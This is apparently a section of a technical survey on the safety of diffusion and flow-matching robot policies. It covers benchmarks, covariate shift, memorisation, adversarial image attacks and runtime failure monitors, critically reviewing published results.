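Some safety checkers determine only whether a pose is safe, not how far it is from danger. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, use such a checker both in training and at run time. Generation starts from a safe pose near the arm's current one. When the network proposes an update $d$, the algorithm tests points along it, finds the first unsafe one, and shortens the update to $\alpha d$ so that it ends just before that point.

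Simply cutting the update short gives the network little information about how to avoid the obstacle. During training the algorithm therefore tests pairs of points on either side of the boundary and uses the answers to estimate the direction $n$ that points into the unsafe region. It then computes gradients as if

$$\frac{\partial(\alpha d)}{\partial d}=\alpha\left(I-\frac{d\,n^\top}{n^\top d}\right),$$

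which tells the network how its proposal would move the stopping point along the boundary.

Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning π0.5, a pretrained robot model, to move a bottle past another bottle with a simulated arm. They used 150 demonstrations, all checked for safety and planned with a 4-centimetre margin around the obstacle.

| Version | Successful episodes | Safe steps | Seconds per action chunk |
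|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.071 |
| Policy started near the current pose | 0 of 30 | 94.12% | 0.076 |
| Safeguard, no boundary gradient | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.808 |
| Safeguard with boundary gradient | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.345 |

In the first row, the policy was trained only on safe demonstrations, yet more than a fifth of its steps were unsafe. The safeguard removed these violations but made generation about 19 times slower. The differences in success between 8, 11 and 13 episodes are too small to mean much.

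The checker used the simulator's exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate, and the obstacle never moved. It checked individual poses but not the motion between them. Because every update has to stop at the boundary, the arm may get stuck when the direct route to a good pose runs through an obstacle. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their straight generation paths may be unreliable when the safe region has a complicated shape.

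### Results on a shared benchmark

DSRL is a collection of recorded datasets and simulated tasks, such as moving a car among hazards, making a robot walk within a speed limit, and driving in traffic. A policy counts as safe on a task if its average cost per episode is within the limit. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 26 tasks with limits of 10 or 5. Chen and colleagues used 38 tasks and a limit of 10. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method stayed within the limit, and its average return over all tasks, including those where it broke the limit.

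| Method | Type | Keswani and colleagues: safe tasks of 26 | Return | Chen and colleagues: safe tasks of 38 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | One-pass policy | 0 | 0.53 | – | – |
| BCQ-Lag | Conventional, Lagrangian | 1 | 0.60 | – | – |
| COptiDICE | Conventional | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.46 |
| CPQ | Conventional | 12 | 0.09 | 17 | 0.20 |
| CCAC | Conventional, adjustable limit | – | – | 20 | 0.18 |
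| CAPS | Conventional, adjustable limit | – | – | 21 | 0.35 |
| CDT | Transformer, adjustable limit | 10 | 0.49 | 16 | 0.41 |
| LSPC | One-pass generative policy | 15 | 0.51 | – | – |
| TREBI | Diffusion planner, cost gradient | – | – | 14 | 0.28 |
| FISOR | Diffusion policy | 26 | 0.36 | 27 | 0.35 |
| SDGD | Diffusion planner, adjustable limit | – | – | 36 | 0.33 |
| FOCAL | One-pass generative policy | 26 | 0.46 | – | – |

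(The counts come from the results for individual tasks. The totals that Chen and colleagues print differ for CPQ, at 14, and TREBI, at 15.)

Plain imitation broke the safety limit on every task because the training recordings contain unsafe behaviour. The methods near the top of the table mostly got their high returns by breaking the limit. A method can also score as safe by doing very little. CPQ stayed within the limit on all nine driving tasks in both studies, but its returns were slightly below zero.

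The strongest conventional method, CAPS, switches between several pretrained policies with different trade-offs between cost and reward, as *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. CAPS had about the same average return as SDGD but stayed within the limit on 15 fewer tasks.

FISOR's perfect record depends partly on the choice of tasks. Of its 11 failures in the larger comparison, 9 were on tasks outside the 26 that Zheng and colleagues originally used. On four of these, which involve driving or moving in circles, its cost was 8 to 16 times the limit. The other two were on tasks where FISOR had originally been safe, so results also vary between studies.

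A method can be rated "safe" in this table and still commit violations. FISOR's objective is zero violations, but its average cost rounded to zero on only 7 of the original 26 tasks. On one car-pushing task, its cost averaged 8.9 per episode, and it was still rated safe.

### The diffusion model or the safety objective?

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on six car tasks, with and without some of its parts. The full method had an average cost of 0.53 times the limit. Replacing the diffusion policy with a Gaussian raised this to 2.27, and removing the objective for infeasible states raised it to 4.09. With either change, the method exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. These results suggest that both parts help keep the cost below the limit, and that the objective helps more.

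FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, suggests that diffusion may not be necessary. It learns feasibility as FISOR does but generates actions with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random vector and a state into an action in one pass. Training moves the actions directly towards higher reward in feasible states and lower violation in infeasible ones, while keeping them near the recorded actions. At run time, FOCAL discards candidate actions that look unsafe and picks the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest. It also varies the candidates less when the robot is close to danger.

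FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks. FOCAL had a higher average return, 0.46 against 0.36, and ran 1,000 steps of a walking task in 1.43 seconds, against about 18 for FISOR. But its average cost was also higher, at 0.43 times the limit against FISOR's 0.25. On the driving tasks, FOCAL had almost three times FISOR's cost for about the same return.

The safety objective therefore seems to account for most of the gain. The policy must be flexible enough to represent varied behaviour, but it doesn't have to be a diffusion model. Using one is also not enough to ensure safety. TREBI, a diffusion planner that steers by a cost gradient, fails on most tasks, and the swapped version of SDGD also failed with the same kind of network.

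A Gaussian policy may be enough in some cases. DRCORL's Gaussian policy stayed within its safety limits, although on only four running tasks, which may offer few distinct ways of moving. The Gaussian version of FISOR did poorly, but this may be partly because it learned by weighted imitation, which tends to average different behaviours.

The case for diffusion is stronger when the limit has to change at run time, since SDGD clearly beat CAPS and CCAC. But CAPS and CCAC differ from SDGD in much more than the type of network, and Chen and colleagues did not test a one-pass policy that separates cost and reward as SDGD does.

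## How do they behave on inputs unlike their training data?

A model trained on recordings of safe behaviour is not guaranteed to behave safely in situations unlike those recordings. A robot meets such situations when someone leaves a hammer on the table or moves a lamp, or when its own small mistakes take it to places no demonstrator went. Diffusion models can also generate bad plans from ordinary inputs, but this section covers unfamiliar ones.

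### Covariate shift

An imitation policy learns from the observations that demonstrators encountered, but once it controls the robot, its own actions determine what it observes next. If the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of where any demonstrator held it, the next camera image differs slightly from every training image. The next action is likely to be a little worse, and the robot can drift further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this mismatch between training and deployment observations *covariate shift*.

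Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar states, and an episode lasts 320 steps. If it recovers from each mistake by the next step, it spends 0.3 steps off course on average. If it never recovers, the average is 46 steps, because it stays off course for the rest of the episode after its first mistake. How long a policy spends off course therefore depends heavily on how it acts in states it has never seen.

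A diffusion policy gives no outward sign when an input is unlike its training data. Denoising produces a clean action chunk whatever the image shows, and because the network learned from smooth motions, the chunk usually looks smooth and purposeful.

Measuring a policy's error on held-out expert recordings doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested flow-matching policies on Tool-Hang, a simulated task in which an arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. With one network, increasing the number of generation steps from one to nine raised the success rate from 36% to 58%, but the error on held-out recordings was 0.053 in both cases. The recordings contain only states that experts reached, so this error doesn't measure whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

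### How action chunks change the problem

A policy that predicts actions in chunks makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. If the policy in the example above decides once every eight steps, with the same 0.1% chance of a mistake per decision, its average time off course without recovery falls from 46 steps to 6.5. This assumes that predicting eight actions is no more error-prone than predicting one.

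The cost is a slower response. Chi and colleagues work through a simple case in which the state follows $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and the demonstrator always chooses $a_t=-Ks_t$. The best prediction of the action $j$ steps ahead is then

$$a_{t+j} = -K(A-BK)^j s_t .$$

This formula omits later disturbances because the policy has not observed them. If something pushes the robot by $w$ just after the observation, the resulting error $j$ steps later is $A^j w$ within the chunk. With a new observation at every step, it would be $(A-BK)^j w$. For $A=1.1$, $B=1$ and $K=0.6$, an error of 1 centimetre grows to 2.1 centimetres after eight steps within the chunk, but would shrink to 0.004 centimetres with step-by-step feedback.

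Chunks do less harm when the machine damps disturbances by itself ($A$ below 1). The type of command also matters. Chi and colleagues found that their policy kept its peak performance with simulated delays of up to four steps when it output target positions. Delay hurt performance more when the policy output velocities, probably because velocity errors add up over time.

None of this is specific to diffusion models. Pan and colleagues found that a policy trained by plain regression can outperform a flow-matching policy that uses shorter action chunks.

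### Do diffusion policies replay stored actions?

A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a policy memorises its training actions and works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and replaying its actions.

In one experiment, researchers trained a policy to grasp a cup using images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. In the 30 training demonstrations, the cup was at evenly spaced positions, with one square of the workspace left empty. The researchers then tested the policy by placing the cup between the training positions, moving it through the empty square, moving it out of the fixed camera's view, and adding distracting objects. In some trials, they replaced the fixed camera's image with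 a picture of a cat or a dog.

To measure recall, they compared each generated motion with the nearest training motion:

$$S = 1-\frac{\text{distance from the generated motion to the nearest training motion}}{\text{distance from that motion to the second nearest}} .$$

He et al. scored how closely a diffusion policy's motions matched its training demonstrations, with 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a motion halfway between two demonstrations. They report scores close to 1 throughout, even when the policy was shown images of a cat and a dog. When a cup stood between training positions, the policy replayed one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them. On very unfamiliar images, it tended to produce the same one or two motions.

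Such a replay can be dangerous because, like the maze plan that runs through a newly placed box, it closely matches the training data but may be wrong for the scene in front of the robot.

He and colleagues also built an explicit lookup table with a learned image encoder. At the training positions, it grasped the cup as reliably as the diffusion policy and took 0.009 seconds per query, compared with the diffusion policy's 2.65. Recall is evidently enough for this task, but the experiment covers only one task and a very small dataset.

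Harder tasks seem to require more than memorisation. On Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues tested a policy that looks up the five nearest training states and takes a weighted average of their actions. It succeeded in at most 12% of trials, compared with 78% for flow matching. The task needs precision, which averaging may have reduced, so the result is stronger evidence against this lookup method than against memorisation in general.

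Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, show more clearly when recall occurs. They used an artificial task in which each observation has four equally good ranges of action. With 1,000 training pairs, each with a different observation, the trained model reproduced the stored action at every training observation, rather than an action from the other three ranges. The theory predicts this because reproducing the stored action minimises the training loss exactly. On new observations, exact recall became rarer as the distance to the nearest training observation grew. With 100,000 pairs, exact recall almost disappeared and the model generalised across all four ranges.

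The small-data model concentrated on a single action at every distance from the data, even where it no longer replayed a stored one. Agreement between its samples is therefore not evidence that the input resembles its training data. This lack of variety also weakens the safety methods that generate several chunks and execute one that passes a check, because nearly identical chunks will probably all fail. Chew Chia and colleagues found that recording several actions for the same observation preserved more variety, though the benefit shrank far from the data. Neither they nor He and colleagues tested large pretrained models such as π0.7, which learn from far more varied data.

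### Disturbances and changed scenes

The disturbance tests in the original Diffusion Policy paper are encouraging but small. In one episode of the physical block-pushing task, Chi and colleagues interfered three times:

- Someone waved a hand in front of the camera for three seconds. The motion became slightly jittery but stayed on course.
- Someone shifted the block while the robot was making final adjustments. The robot started pushing from the opposite side.
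- Someone moved the block after the robot had finished and was leaving. The robot turned back and repositioned it.

Chi and colleagues suggest that the policy may have produced new behaviour, since no demonstrator had turned back in this way. But a displaced block may also look like the start of many demonstrations, in which case the test mainly shows the value of replanning. One episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right or to estimate a failure rate.

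The policies were less robust on two-armed tasks. One that operated a hand-cranked egg beater succeeded in 55% of 20 trials, and a main cause of failure was that the beater started outside the range of positions used in training. Another unrolled a mat with 75% success, but it sometimes missed its first grasp and then got stuck repeating the same motion.

He et al. tested a diffusion policy in seven altered scenes with the cup at a training position. The changes included new objects, different shadows and replaced camera images. The policy reproduced the correct training motion in five scenes and a wrong one in two. Some of its successes with a replaced image may be due to the wrist camera, which could still show the cup.

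*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) studies deliberate interference with these policies. Its baseline test placed a flat patch of random noise, not designed to mislead the policy, on the table in simulation, covering about 5% of the image. On Tool-Hang, success over 50 trials fell from 86% to 12% with a transformer network and from 80% to 56% with a convolutional network. On a block-lifting task, success stayed at 100% with the convolutional network and fell to 90% with the transformer. A harmless new object can thus make one policy fail on most trials and leave another almost unaffected, so a developer has to test the actual task and network.

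Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with regression using the same network designs. They perturbed expert actions in simulation to reach slightly unfamiliar states, then measured how far each policy's output lay from combinations of expert actions at neighbouring states. On Tool-Hang, flow matching stayed closer to these combinations. On the block-pushing task, the regression policies were also more sensitive to the perturbations, averaging 0.90 against 0.45 for flow matching. On two other tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

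This advantage apparently doesn't require a full generative model. A deterministic policy with only two refinement steps, trained with noise added to the action, performed about as well as flow matching. All these policies learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't cover conventional RL policies.

### Steering back towards familiar states

Demonstrators can reduce covariate shift by recording corrections whenever the robot goes off course, but this takes a lot of work and can add poor actions to the data. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) keeps the diffusion policy trained on clean demonstrations and adds a separate dynamics model to help the robot return to them. This model predicts what the robot will see after a given action chunk. Its training data include both failed and successful runs of the policy, which need no labels.

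At run time the method works as follows:

1. Encode the current image as a vector $z$ and find the nearest vector $z^{\mathrm{NN}}$ among the demonstrations.
2. Compute the squared distance $\delta(z)=\|z-z^{\mathrm{NN}}\|^2$. If it is below a threshold, use the ordinary diffusion policy.
3. Otherwise, use the dynamics model $d$ in the last few denoising steps to predict where the noisy chunk $A^k$ would lead, and shift the predicted noise to
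$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta + \eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{A^k}\,\delta\big(d(z,A^k)\big),$$
where $\eta$ is the guidance strength.
4. Execute the first part of the resulting chunk and repeat.

(The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, but with the denoising rule given earlier, that would steer the robot away from the demonstrations.)

Sun and Song tested the method in simulation. They used 20% of the available demonstrations for the first four tasks below and all the demonstrations for Libero-10, a set of ten tasks with written instructions. "Retrained policy" means a diffusion policy trained on the demonstrations plus its own successful runs.

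| Task (success rate) | Diffusion policy | Retrained policy | Latent Policy Barrier | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a nut on a peg | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Two-armed transport | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Block pushing | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Libero-10 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The retrained policy is the most informative comparison because it also benefits from extra runs. Latent Policy Barrier matched it on one task and beat it on the other four. On Tool-Hang, Latent Policy Barrier's advantage narrowed as the number of demonstrations approached the full set.

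CQL is the only conventional RL method in the table, and it is a weak representative. Four of the five tasks gave a reward only on success, which Sun and Song suggest is why CQL scored zero. It reached 0.29 on block pushing, where the reward was more informative. Sun and Song also tested robustness by adding random noise to the actions on the transport task, but they left CQL out. Latent Policy Barrier lost the least performance in that test, but the results don't show how a conventional RL policy would have performed.

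On a physical arm that threads a belt around two pulleys, steering the base policy with a dynamics model raised success from 22 of 40 trials to 30 of 40, with the same starting positions for both methods. The gain is about two standard errors, and the dynamics model had learned from 400 extra runs that the base policy never used. In a cup-placing task, Sun and Song started the arm with its camera facing away from the cup and saucer. In the example they show, the base policy kept moving the wrong way until it reached a joint limit, while the steered policy tilted the camera down, found the objects and finished the task. The two performed equally well from ordinary starting positions.

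Despite its name, the method does not provide the safety guarantee of a control barrier function. It measures distance from the demonstrations but does not separately measure distance from obstacles, so the path back to a familiar state could run into a new obstacle. Sun and Song acknowledge that it corrects only short, local deviations and needs a new dynamics model for each task. Collecting the extra runs also means letting an unreliable policy move the robot, which is easy in simulation but requires safeguards on hardware.

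*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) addresses compounding errors by making retrieval part of the policy. The network receives the nearest demonstrated states, the actions taken there, and the differences between those states and the current one, so it can learn to adjust a stored action instead of only replaying it. It needs no data beyond the demonstrations.

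### Deliberate changes to camera images

An attacker can alter an image in ways that do far more harm than random changes of the same size. Chen and colleagues attacked published diffusion policies on six simulated tasks, with full access to the networks. They changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range, an amount that is hard for a person to notice. The table gives results for the transformer policies trained on skilled demonstrations, with 50 trials per entry. The last two columns show the more damaging of two attack variants.

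| Task (success rate) | Clean images | Random noise | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing (share of target covered) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Moving a can | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lifting a block | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-armed transport | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
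| Tool-Hang | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed perturbation is more worrying because it needs no computation while the robot is running. Printed-style patches on the simulated table also worked, but less consistently. One patch lowered a convolutional network's success on the can task from 98% to 16%, while another had no effect on the same type of network on the block-lifting task.

An attack on the input image can mislead a diffusion policy despite the randomness of denoising. Each action chunk starts from fresh noise that the attacker can't predict, but that noise affects only the actions. Every denoising step uses the same encoded image, so an error in the encoding affects every sample. Chen and colleagues compared encoder outputs for 1,000 training images and found that successful attacks shifted them much further than random noise added to the images did.

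Image perturbations can make a diffusion policy fail, and Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* that such perturbations can also redirect it towards an attacker's goal.

Chen and colleagues didn't test any defences or run trials on physical robots. They also didn't attack a conventional RL policy on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether diffusion policies are more vulnerable. Since the weakness lies in the image encoder, a conventional policy with a similar encoder would probably share it. A safety filter could still stop a dangerous motion if it located obstacles and people with separate sensors, but the attack might also affect a filter that relies on the same cameras as the policy.

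## Can a failure be detected while the robot is running?

A diffusion policy gives no outward sign that a camera image is unfamiliar or an attacker has altered it. Researchers have therefore built *runtime monitors*, separate components that check a policy as it runs and raise an alarm when failure seems likely. Most monitors compare the current run with earlier successful ones, so they do not need a list of obstacles or limits.

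"Failure" in this research nearly always means that the robot didn't finish its task. In the block-pushing test described below, a run fails if the T-shaped block covers less than 90% of its target, even though this harms nobody. A run can also count as a success even if the arm knocks over a glass on the way. Readers can therefore learn little about harm directly from detection rates.

### What a monitor has to work with

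A diffusion planner outputs future states, so a monitor can check them against a map or test how typical the plan is, as the restoration gap does. A diffusion policy outputs a chunk of actions, and sampling again with new noise gives another chunk for the same image. A monitor can therefore draw 30 or 200 chunks and measure how much they differ, though this takes extra computation.

A conventional RL policy outputs one action, or the mean and spread of a simple distribution. Many RL methods also train a value network, which an engineer can run alongside the policy. A sudden drop in the estimated return might then serve as an alarm.

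### Does the robot do what the plan shows?

Showing a planner's output on a screen could mislead people working nearby about where the robot will go, because the robot usually executes only the beginning of a plan before a new one replaces it. Suppose a planner draws fresh noise for every plan, and half of its plans pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. If the screen shows a path on the left, the next plan, one action later, has an even chance of going right. Left-hand plans become more likely as the robot moves left, so the display becomes reliable only when the robot is already well to one side. Starting each plan from the previous one would make the display steadier.

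In *Looking Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that flow-matching policies can switch between plausible behaviours from one action chunk to the next, which makes the motion jerky. They sample several chunks and favour those that continue the recent motion. This raised task success by 6 to 18 percentage points, and it should also make the robot easier to predict.

A plan can mislead an observer even if the planner sticks to it. SafeDiffuser's plans for the hopping robot kept to a height limit that the robot then broke. An observer would learn more from many sampled plans than from one. If 30 out of 100 plans go right, a person standing on the right should not rely on a screen that shows a single plan going left. But the samples describe only the next plan, and later plans may differ. An engineer can find out how far ahead a display is reliable by logging every plan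 and comparing it with the motion that followed. Lee and Choi compared planned and simulated states in this way, but only one step ahead.

### The consistency test

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this switching as a warning sign. Their consistency test, STAC, relies on the overlap between successive chunks. If a chunk covers 16 actions and the robot executes 8, the last 8 actions of one chunk and the first 8 of the next describe the same moments. The test works as follows:

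1. Sample a batch of chunks, for example 256, and execute the first part of one of them.
2. At the next query, sample a new batch from the new image.
3. Measure the distance $\hat D$ between the two batches over the moments that both cover.
4. Add the distance to a running total, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $\kappa$ be a similarity that is 1 for identical actions and close to 0 for very different ones. For old samples $a$ and new samples $b$, the squared distance is

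$$\hat D^2 = \mathbb E[\kappa(a,a')] + \mathbb E[\kappa(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(a,b)].$$

This value is zero if both batches are split evenly between left and right, even though individual chunks differ greatly. It is 2 if every chunk in the old batch goes left and every chunk in the new one goes right.

A policy can also fail while its predictions remain consistent, for instance by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore add a slower check. They give a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and ask it whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. When given a single image instead of the video, it flagged every run as a failure.

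| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | Consistency test | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| | Video check | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
| | Both | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
| Pushing a chair (real) | Consistency test | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| | Video check | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

(Times for the box are for runs with altered boxes.)

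The chair results come from only 10 failed and 10 successful runs. In the box task, a monitor that measured how closely images resembled those from successful runs gave a false alarm on every successful run with an altered box. The consistency test gave false alarms on 7% of those runs, so it distinguished unfamiliar boxes from actual failures. But a much simpler score, the denoising loss on the policy's own actions, was 94% accurate on this task, against 96% for the consistency test. The consistency test had a clearer advantage in block pushing, where several routes are valid.

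### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set a monitor's threshold from successful runs, using a method called *conformal calibration*. Suppose an engineer records the monitor's highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold and triggers a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

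In general, to keep the false-alarm probability at or below $\delta$ with $M$ calibration runs, the engineer sorts their scores and picks number

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

from the bottom. For 50 runs and $\delta=0.05$, that is the 49th. For 10 runs it would be the 11th, which doesn't exist. Ten runs can support a bound of 1 in 11, or about 9%, but not 5%. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair test on 10 runs with a nominal rate of 5%, so that setting did not have a 5% guarantee.

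The calculation uses one score per run because a robot gets many chances to trigger an alarm. If each of 50 steps independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a poor threshold. If the threshold is the highest score from 10 calibration runs, there is an 11% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%.

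The bound covers only false alarms on successful runs like those used for calibration. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. The bound also no longer holds if the lighting changes, the camera moves or a new object appears, which is when a monitor is most needed. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of detecting failures, and that such a guarantee would require calibrating on failed runs.

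### FAIL-Detect: a score learned from success

FAIL-Detect, a system by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, needs no failed runs for training either. Its best-performing score looks only at what the robot observes:

1. Train a flow network on observations from successful runs, so that it turns each observation into something resembling Gaussian noise.
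2. At run time, pass the latest observation through the network to get a vector $z$, and use $\|z\|^2$ as the score.
3. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies over the run.

If the observation consists of 64 numbers and the network has learned well, ordinary observations score around 64, mostly between 40 and 90. A score of 200 would suggest that the robot is seeing something new.

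The threshold changes during a run because some moments, such as a grasp, produce higher scores even in successful runs. The average score at each moment comes from one group of successful runs. A second group shows how far individual runs rise above that average, which sets the width of a band that most successful runs should stay inside from start to finish.

Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated arm tasks, both in ordinary conditions and with the camera raised by 10 centimetres partway through. They also tested the scores on a real two-armed robot folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. With the best score in each setting, *balanced accuracy* averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. These averages overstate the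 accuracy to expect in practice, because an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which one will do best.

FAIL-Detect's flow-based score usually raised its alarm before a typical successful run would have ended, while the consistency test nearly always did so after that point. The flow-based score was also faster, taking about 0.04 seconds per step against 1.45 seconds for the consistency test with 256 samples. But in Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came as a part slipped from the gripper or a fold went wrong, which helps prevent further damage but is too late to prevent the error itself.

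Tests on the real robot also showed the limits of calibration. Xu and colleagues changed the conditions by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it in one task, and by using a green towel instead of a white or grey one in the other. With thresholds from ordinary conditions, most methods flagged most of the runs, and some flagged nearly every successful one. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successful runs were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but engineers can do that only for changes they foresee.

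### FIPER: unfamiliar and uncertain

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain. They require both because an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, and a policy can be briefly uncertain during a successful run.

A detector can measure how unfamiliar a camera image is by comparing the outputs of two networks that both receive the policy's encoding of the image. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first's outputs. The outputs are similar for familiar images and usually differ more for new ones, so the detector uses the size of the difference as its score.

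To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks and divides the space around the gripper into cells. For each future moment, it counts the share $p_c$ of samples in each cell and computes the entropy

$$E=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c .$$

FIPER then adds up the entropies over the chunk. It sums both scores over a sliding window of recent queries, so one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm, and compares each sum with its own threshold.

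Entropy can help distinguish uncertainty from a choice between several valid behaviours. If half the samples pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their variance is large, but they fill only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. Samples scattered evenly over 16 cells have an entropy of 4 bits. However, six equally good options give 2.6 bits, which is more than an uncertain policy gives when its samples fall in only four neighbouring cells. The consistency test handles multiple valid behaviours less well when the policy settles on one side of the pillar. If the old batch is split evenly and the new one all goes left, the squared distance in the formula above is 0.5, although nothing has gone wrong.

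Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). The averages depend strongly on how the two scores are combined and on the type of threshold:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean alarm time (share of longest run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
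| Both scores are high | Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either score is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Römer and colleagues prefer the third row, which has the best balance of accuracy and early warning, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. Even in the first two rows, false alarms exceeded the nominal rates of 1% to 10%, probably because most test runs involved altered objects or positions. The team also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same runs they used to set the thresholds. Strictly, the guarantee requires separate runs, because a network fits its training data better than new data and the threshold may come out too low.

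A false-alarm rate of 35% would be hard to tolerate if the robot rarely failed. If 1 run in 100 fails and the rates in the third row still hold, 1,000 runs would include 9 detected failures and about 350 false alarms, so people would soon start to ignore the alarms.

FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for the consistency test. The comparison may slightly favour FIPER, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its results on these same tasks, and FIPER has two windows to tune.

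They also found a weakness in adding up scores over a whole run, as the consistency test does. Failed runs often last until the time limit, so their totals grow larger even if no single step is unusual. If every step adds 1 to the total and successful runs take at most 30 steps, a threshold of 30 catches any run that takes longer. Such a monitor works partly as a timer, which would explain why the consistency test detected failures so late in Xu and colleagues' tests.

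### ReAP: predicting where the next chunk leads

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a forecast. A scene may look fine until the robot carries out a bad action, so their monitor evaluates the proposed chunk before the robot executes it:

1. Train a detector on images from successful and failed runs. The target risk is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.
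2. Freeze the detector, and train a second network to predict how its internal description of the scene will change after the next few actions.
3. At run time, apply the detector both to the current image and to the predicted description, and raise an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold.

The forecast depends on the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

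They also tested the earlier monitors on newer policies in simulation. π0 and π0.5 are predecessors of π0.7. Fast-WAM also generates chunks of actions, while OpenVLA outputs one action per query. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the mean alarm time in brackets as a fraction of the run. A missed failure counts as an alarm time of 1.

| Monitor | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
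| Consistency test | 0.578 (0.24) | 0.554 (0.35) | 0.506 (0.27) | – |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 0.862 (0.45) | 0.775 (0.56) | 0.561 (0.77) | 0.531 (0.81) |
| FIPER | 0.866 (0.52) | 0.815 (0.49) | 0.597 (0.59) | 0.808 (0.81) |
| ReAP | 0.865 (0.40) | 0.785 (0.31) | 0.779 (0.59) | 0.770 (0.33) |

The consistency test's accuracy was close to that of guessing, so its early alarms mean little. FIPER matched or beat ReAP's accuracy on three of the four policies but raised its alarms later on those three. ReAP did best on the measure that combines accuracy with early warning, and its accuracy varied less between policies than the accuracy of FIPER or of FAIL-Detect's score.

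ReAP had an advantage, however, because it learned from failed runs, while FAIL-Detect's score and FIPER used only successful ones. This doesn't fully explain the result, since another monitor trained on failed runs reached only 0.56 to 0.64 on Fast-WAM. Collecting failures is easy in simulation but can be dangerous on a real robot. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that ReAP's performance on new tasks may depend on which failures were in its training data.

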